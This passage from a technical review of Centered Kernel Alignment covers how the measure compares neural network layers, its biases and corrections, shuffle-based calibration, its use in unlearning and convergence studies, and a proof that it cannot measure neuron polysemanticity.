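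CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² × √Σⱼμⱼ²).

Both formulas add up the same squared inner products, but CKA weights each by the variances of the two directions. If one direction has ten times the standard deviation of another in both layers, a match along it counts 10,000 times as much.

A single strong direction can therefore produce a high CKA score. Suppose two layers each have 100 directions, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. The strong direction is identical in both layers, and the weak ones are uncorrelated with every direction in the other layer. The shared direction accounts for about half of each layer's variance, but CKA is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, while the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.01.

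Kornblith and colleagues found that real networks mainly share their high-variance directions. They compared pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights, checking how each network's Gram matrix acted on the other's principal directions. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

Whether this weighting is a strength or a weakness depends on what the smaller directions do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random weights. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By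 then, a linear classifier that judged the sentiment of sentences from the remaining activations had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Projection-weighted CCA detected the change after they had deleted about 55% of the components, when accuracy was still 75%.

PWCCA did worse in a test of the opposite kind. It rated the seventh layer of one BERT model as closer to every other layer of that model than to the seventh layer of another. CKA could distinguish the second model's seventh layer from the first model's fourth or tenth layer. Ding and colleagues also tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It performed between CKA and PWCCA in both tests.

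### Other kernels and the choice of bandwidth

The general form of CKA can use similarities other than inner products. The usual alternative is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Two inputs at the same point have a similarity of 1, which falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. A small σ emphasises close neighbours and treats all distant pairs as about equally dissimilar. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, computed separately for each layer. If a layer's activations double, so does its σ, and the score stays the same. With a fixed σ, the score would not be invariant to isotropic scaling.

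When the bandwidth σ is large, CKA with a Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same score as linear CKA. Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². For large σ, the kernel exp(−d²/2σ²) is close to 1 − d²/2σ², where d is the distance between the layer's activations for two inputs. Centering removes the constant 1 and turns the matrix of squared distances into a multiple of the centered linear Gram matrix. The scaling factor doesn't affect the CKA score.

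Networks A and C both have a median distance of 1 between images. Their Gaussian CKA is 0.64 for σ = 0.5, 0.70 for σ = 1 and 0.713 for σ = 2, compared with a linear CKA of 0.714.

To capture nonlinear structure, Alvarez suggests choosing a bandwidth below the representation's eccentricity, which is its largest distance between inputs divided by its median distance. When comparing two layers, one uses the larger of their eccentricities, which for A and C is 1.41. In high-dimensional layers, distances tend to be nearly equal, so the eccentricity is close to 1 and a bandwidth well above the median distance adds almost nothing to linear CKA. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, traced the effect to the kernel's geometry. As σ grows, the distances the kernel implies between inputs become proportional to the ordinary distances.

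### Finding corresponding layers

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for similarity indexes. When two networks with the same architecture are trained from different random initial weights, each layer in the first should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the second. They trained ten convolutional networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10, compared every pair, and recorded how often each index was highest for the correct layer. They left out the output layer, so random guessing among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

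They repeated the test with the encoders of ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, which alternate between attention and a feed-forward network. They recorded activations for 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) at four places in each sublayer. The last is after the residual connection, which adds the sublayer's input to its output.

| Index | Correct layer, convolutional networks (%) | Correct sublayer, Transformers after the residual connection (%) |
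|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 98.1 |
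| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 90.0 |

In the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while the CCA variants performed close to chance or below it. Other variance thresholds did not improve SVCCA. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation, was right only 22.2% of the time, so most of CKA's advantage over it comes from dividing by each layer's similarity with itself.

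The Transformer results are less one-sided. Every index was much more accurate than the 8% expected from guessing among 12 sublayers, and mean squared CCA was more accurate than linear CKA at three of the four places. Linear CKA was more accurate only directly after a step that rescales each neuron separately. That step does not affect CCA, so its accuracy was the same before and after. After the rescaling, CKA also showed that attention sublayers are more similar to each other than to feed-forward sublayers, which the other methods did not show there.

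The choice of kernel also affected accuracy. After the residual connection, changing from linear CKA to a Gaussian kernel with σ at 0.4 times the median distance raised accuracy from 73.6% to 98.1%. Kornblith and colleagues use linear CKA by default because the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, but this case is a good reason to check both. The test only measures whether an index ranks the correct layer first, so a perfect result does not show that a score such as 0.8 has any fixed meaning.

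### Depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to look for signs that a network had more layers than it could use. They repeated the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times and trained each version on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% at double depth, then fell to 93.7% at four times the original depth and 91.3% at eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supported the idea that these similar layers contributed little.

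A residual network did not show this problem. Its similarity map had a grid pattern because activations after residual connections resembled each other but not the activations inside the blocks between connections. In comparisons between networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers seemed to fit between the layers of the shallower one.

Wider networks were more similar to each other, as Morcos and colleagues had found with PWCCA. Early layers approached a CKA of 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network in the experiment.

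To study the effect of training data, the researchers trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. The two groups developed similar early layers, but their later layers differed. Both groups were much less similar to untrained networks, so the architecture alone does not explain the resemblance. The researchers also computed CKA within each class for CIFAR-10 networks and averaged the results. These were similar to the results for all images together, so the separation between classes does not explain the resemblance either.

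### How CKA relates to representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists compared systems through tables of similarities long before CKA was used for neural networks. Their standard method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), records the distance between every pair of stimuli in each system and then compares the two tables. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that adding a centering step to a common form of RSA makes it identical to linear CKA.

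The squared distance between inputs i and j can be written in terms of the Gram matrix K:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column. Centering the rows and columns removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. The factor −2 appears in both systems, so it does not affect the cosine between their tables. The same argument works for the Gaussian kernel, so Gaussian CKA is a centered version of topological RSA, a recent RSA variant that compresses large distances.

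The equivalence requires squared Euclidean distances, centered tables and comparison by cosine. RSA typically leaves out the centering, and some versions compare the distances by rank. These choices can change the score considerably. For networks A and C, the cosine between the tables of squared distances is 0.87 without centering and 0.714 with it. The ordinary correlation between the six pairwise squared distances, another common choice, is 0.51. Reports of RSA scores should therefore state the distance measure, the comparison method and whether the tables were centered.

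Without centering, the score can also be well above zero for unrelated systems, because distances are never negative. Suppose one neuron responds to three stimuli with 1, −1 and 0, and another with 1, 1 and −2. The responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0, but the uncentered cosine is 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can give a lower cosine. He considers this an argument for centering but thinks the question needs more research.

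### Using the score as a distance

Researchers who cluster many networks need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which ensures that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kunz and colleagues point out that the usual measures based on CKA, CCA and RSA can violate this inequality.

The distance 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality. For example, it is 0.286 between A and C and also between A and the mirror image of C, in which the cat neuron is the weak one. But between C and its mirror image it is 0.98, far more than the sum of the other two distances. Using the angle whose cosine is CKA as the distance fixes this. The angles are 44.4, 44.4 and 88.9 degrees, and before rounding the largest does not exceed the sum of the other two.

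*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) divides each layer's centered Gram matrix by the layer's number of neurons, then takes the ordinary distance between the two matrices. This measure also obeys the triangle inequality, but it depends on the overall scale of the activations because it lacks CKA's normalisation.

### A current use: does unlearning change a network's layers?

Machine unlearning is a natural application for CKA because it raises a question about whole layers. A classifier may stop recognising a class because its internal representation has changed, or only because its output has. In their unlearning study, Yong and colleagues removed one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the layer before the output with that of ten retrained networks. An eleventh served as a control. SSD, SCRUB and Amnesiac are three of the unlearning methods they tested:

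| Network | Accuracy on removed class (%) | Mean CKA with retrained networks, removed class | Mean CKA with retrained networks, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Retrained control | 0 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SSD | 0 | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 0.087 | 0.786 |

By CKA, SSD hardly brought the network closer to the retrained ones, and SCRUB and Amnesiac moved it further away, although all three methods appear successful when judged only by accuracy on the removed class. The researchers also measured how much retrained networks differ among themselves, which gives the comparison a baseline. On the removed class, the reference interval for CKA between retrained networks was 0.777 to 0.836, and every unlearning method fell outside it.

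The result depends on the layer. In the three earlier layers tested, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Centering can also hide differences between networks. Yong and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs but have different internal activations, using an example that adds the same vector to the activations of every image in the removed class. CKA computed on those images alone would still be 1, because centering removes the shift. The researchers therefore also measured how the average activation moved.

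A low CKA does not show that information about the class remains. When the researchers trained the networks again on five images of the removed class, SSD's networks regained 90% accuracy on it after 25 to 35 rounds. Seven of the ten retrained networks also reached 90%, but took 44 to 48 rounds. This fits the idea that SSD had left some information about the class in its networks. Amnesiac's networks, which had the lowest CKA of the three methods, did not recover within the time allowed.

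It is also debatable whether an unlearned network should resemble a retrained one internally. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) applied CKA to two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100 and again found that early layers stayed similar while later ones changed more. Unlearning did not necessarily bring the networks closer to the retrained ones. The paper concludes that unlearning can succeed without producing the same internal representations as retraining.

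## Checking whether a similarity score means anything

A similarity score can be high for two layers that have nothing in common, and low for two layers that support the same classifier. The usual causes are too few inputs, no comparison with chance, a few directions or inputs that dominate the score, and differences that don't affect what the network does. Papers also use the name CKA for several formulas that give different numbers. Each of these problems has a check.

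### Too few inputs

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and p columns of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The two layers are unrelated, so their score should be 0. Linear CKA is ‖Y^T X‖²_F divided by ‖X^T X‖_F ‖Y^T Y‖_F, and the typical size of each part is easy to work out:

- Each of the p² entries of Y^T X adds up n products of independent numbers. Its mean is 0 but its mean square is n, so the numerator is about np².
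- Each of the p diagonal entries of X^T X adds up n squares and has a mean square of n² + 2n. Each of the other p(p − 1) entries has a mean square of n. Together they make ‖X^T X‖²_F about np(n + p + 1), and ‖Y^T Y‖²_F is the same size.

The expected score is therefore about

np² / (np(n + p + 1)) = p / (n + p + 1).

Centering replaces n with n − 1, which gives p/(n + p). With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.80. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs, 19 times the number of neurons.

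*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for random layers of different widths. It is equivalent to the geometric mean of p/(n + p + 1) for the two layers, where n is the number of inputs and p is the number of neurons in a layer. With 1,000 inputs, a random layer of 4,096 neurons scores 0.22 against a random layer of 64 neurons, 0.52 against one of 512 and 0.80 against one of 4,096. If a network's layers get wider with depth, a plot of these scores would seem to show similarity growing with depth.

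Related layers have the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that if two Gaussian layers share part of their signal, however small, linear CKA between them tends to 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

Real neurons are correlated, so a layer of 4,096 neurons behaves like a smaller random one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact expression for the average CKA over all possible reorderings of one layer's inputs:

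√(PR(X) × PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It equals the square of the sum of the centered Gram matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. A layer that varies equally in ten directions has a participation ratio of 10, and one that varies almost entirely in one direction has a ratio near 1. For networks A and B from the earlier examples, both ratios are 2 and n is 4, so the average CKA is 2/3. Of the 24 possible orders of the four images, 8 give a CKA of 1 and 16 give 0.5.

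The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which hold each input's inner product with itself. These entries are positive in both layers even if the layers are unrelated, so their products always add to the score. In the random example they account for the whole expected numerator. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted from earlier statistical work, leaves them out:

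HSIC_u(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1^T K̃ 1)(1^T L̃ 1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × 1^T K̃L̃ 1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

K̃ and L̃ are the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and the last two terms do the centering. The formula needs at least four inputs. Using it for all three HSIC terms in CKA gives debiased CKA, which can be negative. Debiased CKA between networks A and B is still 1 when the images are in the correct order. It is −0.5 in the 16 orders where ordinary CKA is 0.5, so the average over all 24 orders is 0. Shi and colleagues show that this average is 0 in general, and that the typical distance from 0 with n inputs is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs.

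Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on random data. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns (their formula gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000), while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. One set came from brain scans (fMRI), with 720 images and roughly 1,000 measurement points in the primary visual cortex. The other came from magnetic sensors outside the head (MEG). When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA barely fell for fMRI and did not fall at all for MEG, where it still indicated substantial similarity. Debiased CKA was 0 for the shuffled data. With the correct order, it was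 slightly positive for fMRI and still 0 for MEG. Debiased CKA also reproduced a known pattern in which early visual areas match a classifier's lower layers and later areas match its upper ones.

Recording only some of the neurons causes an error in the opposite direction. In Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features*, the analysis treats the recorded neurons as a sample from a larger population. Debiased CKA then underestimates the similarity of the two full populations. The true value is multiplied by about

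1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the populations and q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of neurons recorded. In one of their simulations, both populations had 300 dimensions and were perfectly aligned, and they sampled 200 neurons from each. The formula gives 0.40 instead of 1. The error arises in the denominator of CKA, which compares each sample of neurons with itself and so counts every neuron's match with itself. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that removes these matches as well.

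This second correction is important for brain recordings and for anyone who saves a random subset of a layer's neurons to reduce storage. It is unnecessary if the activation matrix contains the whole layer and the question is about that layer. It can also change the result greatly. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the estimator stayed near its maximum for layers with a shared signal, far above debiased CKA, and varied widely for unrelated layers.

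### Comparing the score with chance

Debiasing works for CKA, but other indexes need corrections of their own, and many have none. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any index. It estimates the chance level by shuffling the inputs:

1. Compute the score s for X and Y with their inputs in matching order.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Do this K times.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. For K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
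4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1 and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value.
5. If s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

For example, if the score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.81, the calibrated score is 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. A score of 1 stays at 1 as long as the threshold is below 1. For networks A and B, about a third of the shuffles also give 1, so the p-value is about 0.33, and a perfect match on four images is no evidence that the two layers are related.

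Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little compute for CKA, because the Gram matrices are computed only once and each shuffle reorders one of them. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. CCA and its variants take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

The shuffled scores also show that the chance level differs between indexes. In simulations with unrelated layers, the mean canonical correlation was highest when there were about as many neurons as inputs, and fell for wider layers. Projection-weighted CCA approached its maximum once there were at least as many neurons as inputs. SVCCA changed little with width because the researchers kept a small, fixed number of directions.

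Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video and words from the same sentence are not, so one should shuffle within groups or move whole groups together.

Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 layer pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one. The reported maximum must therefore be compared with maxima obtained by chance. Each shuffle applies the same new order to all layers of the second network, after which all 768 scores are recomputed and the highest is kept. In simulations with unrelated layers, deeper networks still scored higher when each pair was calibrated separately before taking the maximum.

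A small p-value shows that two layers are more similar than expected by chance, but not that they are very similar. Showing that requires a reference group of networks that should be similar, such as the separately retrained classifiers in the unlearning study by Yong and colleagues.

### Did large models converge?

Calibration changed the evidence for the well-known Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network is trained on images and another on text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers.

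They also used mutual nearest neighbours, the measure Huh and colleagues mainly relied on. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each layer and calculates the share that appear in both lists, then averages that share over all inputs. With n inputs, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), about 1% for k = 10 here, regardless of the width of the layers.

The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking:

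| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend for more capable models to be more similar largely disappears in global measures but remains in shared neighbours. For linear CKA, it would be more accurate to say that the trend weakened, because a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. The models also remained similar, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both kinds of measure.

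Gröger and colleagues then tried Gaussian CKA with a very small bandwidth, which compares exact distances between close neighbours. Raw scores were near 1, but they fell to about 0 after calibration. The models seem to agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion, arguing that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.30, while a larger model's best score is 0.55 and its threshold is 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the smaller model now scores higher, even if the larger model's best pair of layers has a low chance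 level. In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They consider global convergence an open question.

This is a good reason to calibrate fixed layers as well as the maximum. But it does not obviously explain the result for debiased CKA, which has a chance level of 0 for every pair of layers and still lost its trend.

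The neighbour score depends on both the number of neighbours, k, and the number of inputs, n. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on much larger sets of inputs if k stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of inputs, but ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%, so the larger set requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When they increased k in proportion to n, the overlap stayed almost stable. A neighbour score should therefore be reported with both k and n.

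CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree without either being wrong. If one model's distances are a nonlinear but always increasing function of the other's, every input keeps the same neighbours, but CKA can fall. Two common training objectives provably lead to this difference in a simplified setting.

The inputs can also be noisy. In Kutlu (2026), *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, the noise comes from captions, because each caption mentions only part of a scene and another person would describe it differently. This noise lowers CKA between an image model and a language model, especially if the language model is sensitive to wording. If each image has at least two captions, we can estimate the effect by comparing a language model's activations for the first set of captions with its activations for the second. Observed CKA is then the product of the corrected CKA and a reliability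 factor for each model.

Kutlu compared 16 language models with one image model on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every model with 7 billion. On the videos, the encoder scored lower than the Pythia models after the correction. An estimate from two captions predicted the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions with a mean error of at most 0.004, which strongly supports the method. Within the Pythia family, larger models had lower raw scores, mostly because their activations varied more between captions of the same scene, a cause that neither debiasing nor shuffling would have revealed.

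### A few dominant directions or inputs

A score can be far above chance and still depend on very little of the layer, because one strong shared direction can dominate CKA. If two layers share a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 and each has 50 unrelated directions with an eigenvalue of 1, CKA is 10,000/10,050, or 0.995, although the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/51, or 0.02. Shuffling would not expose the problem, because the participation ratio is 150²/10,050, or 2.2, which puts the chance level at only about 0.002 with 1,000 inputs.

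Two simple checks can reveal that a high CKA score depends on one strong direction. One is to report the participation ratio, which here is 2.2, very low for a layer with 51 directions. The other is to remove the strongest direction from both layers and recompute CKA. Here it drops from 0.995 to 0. If the layers had shared all 51 directions, it would have stayed at 1.

A single input can dominate the score in the same way. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) derived the value that linear CKA approaches as the activations for some inputs move farther in one direction and the rest stay where they are. If only one input's activations move, and they started at a typical distance from the mean, this limit is about √PR/(n − 1), where PR is the layer's participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. With a participation ratio of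 10 and 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.0003, even though the two activation matrices agree on 9,999 inputs.

The researchers tested this on the last layer before the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the activations for one class of images further from the others, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original activations fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image had a similar effect, but only over a much larger distance. In an artificial dataset with two clusters, Gaussian CKA was also sensitive to moving one cluster, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance. A narrow bandwidth can therefore reduce this sensitivity, but the score then reflects only the closest inputs.

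Davari and colleagues then deliberately changed CKA by training the network further to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen map of CKA scores between its layers. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.5% after they made all layers look similar to each other, and 85.4% after they made them all look different. They also produced maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a sword, from networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with uniformly similar layers, training had moved part of one class far away from all other images, much as the theory suggests.

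Davari and colleagues say that many applications will not involve deliberate changes like these, but dominant inputs also occur naturally. They cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a few images with shared characteristics caused the large blocks of similar layers that CKA shows in very wide or deep networks. To check for dominant inputs, one can multiply the two centered Gram matrices entry by entry and sum each row, which gives each input's contribution to the numerator of CKA. If a handful of inputs contribute most of it, one should recompute the score without them.

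### Whether the score tracks a difference that matters

A score can pass all the arithmetic checks above and still be unrelated to anything the network does. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one with no training. CKA between their early layers was high, but the layers had very different filters, and simple classifiers trained on their activations did not perform equally well.

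Ding and colleagues developed a general test for this, beyond the experiments with deleted components described earlier. It starts with a collection of layers and a measurable behaviour, such as the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each layer's activations. The most accurate layer serves as the reference. For every other layer, one records how far its accuracy is from the reference and how dissimilar the index says it is. A good index should rank the layers in roughly the same order as the differences in accuracy. These are the rank correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match:

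| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed and depth, BERT | Classifying question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random seed and depth, BERT | Classifying sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random seed and deleted components, BERT | Classifying sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for fine-tuning, BERT | Accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
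| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning, BERT | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning, BERT | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random seed and depth, image classifier | Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Random seed, image classifier | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The researchers could not compute PWCCA for the image classifiers because there were fewer inputs than neurons.

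No index was best on every test. CKA was slightly ahead when depth varied, but clearly behind when the researchers deleted components. PWCCA showed the opposite pattern. Procrustes was always close to the best, and Ding and colleagues suggest this is because moderate differences between singular values affect it. If two layers have the same directions but different singular values, the Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between those values, whereas the largest values dominate CKA.

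The fourth row shows the most encouraging result. Similarity computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted how differently the models would behave on misleading ones, where their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. So some of the variation between random seeds is meaningful, and an index that ignores it is not always better. But on antonyms, numbers and corrupted images, all three indexes were weak or nearly useless predictors. A study that uses CKA to argue that two models will behave alike on unusual data would need separate evidence.

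Klabunde and colleagues released a newer benchmark, ReSi, in 2025. Gröger and colleagues cite it as one of several evaluations in which the choice of measure could change the conclusion. For a particular study, a small version of Ding and colleagues' test is probably more informative than any general ranking. The researcher takes a few networks known to differ in the behaviour of interest and checks whether the index separates them.

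Greater similarity does not necessarily mean better networks. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate, noisy samples from the same source. Reducing the noise always made the networks in a pair more alike, but adding training data made them less alike at first and then more alike. More similar networks did not necessarily have lower error on new data. The similarity measure was based on neighbours, so the result may not carry over to CKA in detail.

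### Which version of CKA?

Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code that accompanied five papers and found 12 distinct versions of CKA. The versions differ in three parts:

- the kernel, which can be linear or Gaussian, with various bandwidths
- the estimator of HSIC, which can be the standard one, the unbiased one, or a third that centers the Gram matrices and then ignores their diagonals
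- the final score, which can be CKA itself or the angle whose cosine is CKA

Networks A and C show how much this can matter:

| Version | Score for A and C |
|---|---|
| Linear kernel, standard estimator | 0.71 |
| Linear kernel, diagonals ignored after centering | 0.59 |
| Linear kernel, unbiased estimator | 0.51 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.5 × median distance, standard estimator | 0.64 |
| Linear kernel, standard estimator, as an angle in radians | 0.78 |

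Using only four images exaggerates the differences between estimators, which shrink as the number of inputs grows. Unlike a similarity score, the angle decreases as the layers become more similar, and 0 means a perfect match.

Cloos and colleagues also found that, on bigger datasets, different versions gave widely varying scores to the same pair of matrices. They generated 100 pairs of matrices with 40 inputs and 20 neurons, adding different amounts of noise to one matrix in each pair. No simple conversion could turn one version's scores into another's, so readers cannot correct for the difference. The researchers maintain a Python library with about 100 similarity measures from 14 packages, so readers can run another paper's version on their own data.

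A reported CKA score should come with the kernel and its bandwidth, the HSIC estimator, and the form of the final score. Readers also need the number of inputs and neurons, the layout of any convolutional layers, and whether the score is for a fixed pair of layers or the highest of many. For most comparisons of whole layers, a sensible default is to choose the layers in advance, use a linear kernel with the unbiased estimator, and report the range of shuffled scores next to the result.

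## Why a layer similarity score cannot say how polysemantic a neuron is

A debiased CKA score does not show how many unrelated features each neuron responds to, even when every detail of its calculation is reported. Using more inputs or comparing more networks would not help. The limitation follows, by a short proof, from the invariance to rotation that Kornblith and colleagues deliberately built into CKA.

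### The proof

Let m(X) be any measure of how polysemantic a layer's neurons are. A simple choice is the average number of features, from a fixed list, that affect a neuron's activation. With "cat" and "car" on the list, m is 1 for network A and 2 for network B.

1. Linear CKA is the cosine between two centered Gram matrices, so it depends on a layer X only through XX^T.
2. An orthogonal transformation Q leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)^T = XQQ^T X^T = XX^T. Therefore CKA(XQ, Z) = CKA(X, Z) for every third layer Z.
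3. Network B is AQ, where Q has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A and B therefore have the same CKA with every third layer.
4. Suppose some function F could compute m from a layer's CKA with reference layers Z₁, …, Z_k. F would receive the same k numbers for A as for B, so it would return the same answer for both. But m is 1 for A and 2 for B, so no such F exists.

Using more reference layers, or different ones, would not help to distinguish A from B, because even the full n × n Gram matrix is not enough to tell them apart.

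Conversely, if two layers of equal width have the same Gram matrix, they differ only by rotations and reflections. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) uses this classical result in linear algebra to work out when two neural codes have the same similarity matrix. To prove it, suppose XX^T = YY^T and write this shared matrix as UΛU^T, keeping only its r positive eigenvalues. Then X = UΛ^½V^T and Y = UΛ^½W^T, where V and W each have r perpendicular columns of length 1. Some orthogonal matrix Q turns the columns of V into those of W, so V^T Q = W^T and XQ = Y. If one layer is narrower, adding neurons that always output 0 makes the widths equal without changing its Gram matrix.

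A rotation can change polysemanticity by far more than one feature per neuron. Suppose each of the 512 neurons in a layer responds to a single, different feature. Multiplying the layer's activations by a rescaled Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/√512 or −1/√512, makes every neuron respond to all 512 features, each at about 4% of its original strength. CKA between the original and rotated layers is still exactly 1.

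Despite the proof, CKA could still correlate with polysemanticity in a particular collection of trained networks. But the correlation would depend on those networks, and establishing it would require measuring their neurons' polysemanticity in another way.

### The same proof for other indexes

Gaussian CKA depends on the distances between inputs, which can be computed from the Gram matrix, so steps 2 to 4 apply to it unchanged. They also apply to debiased CKA, the Procrustes distance, the overlap of nearest neighbours and RSA with Euclidean distances.

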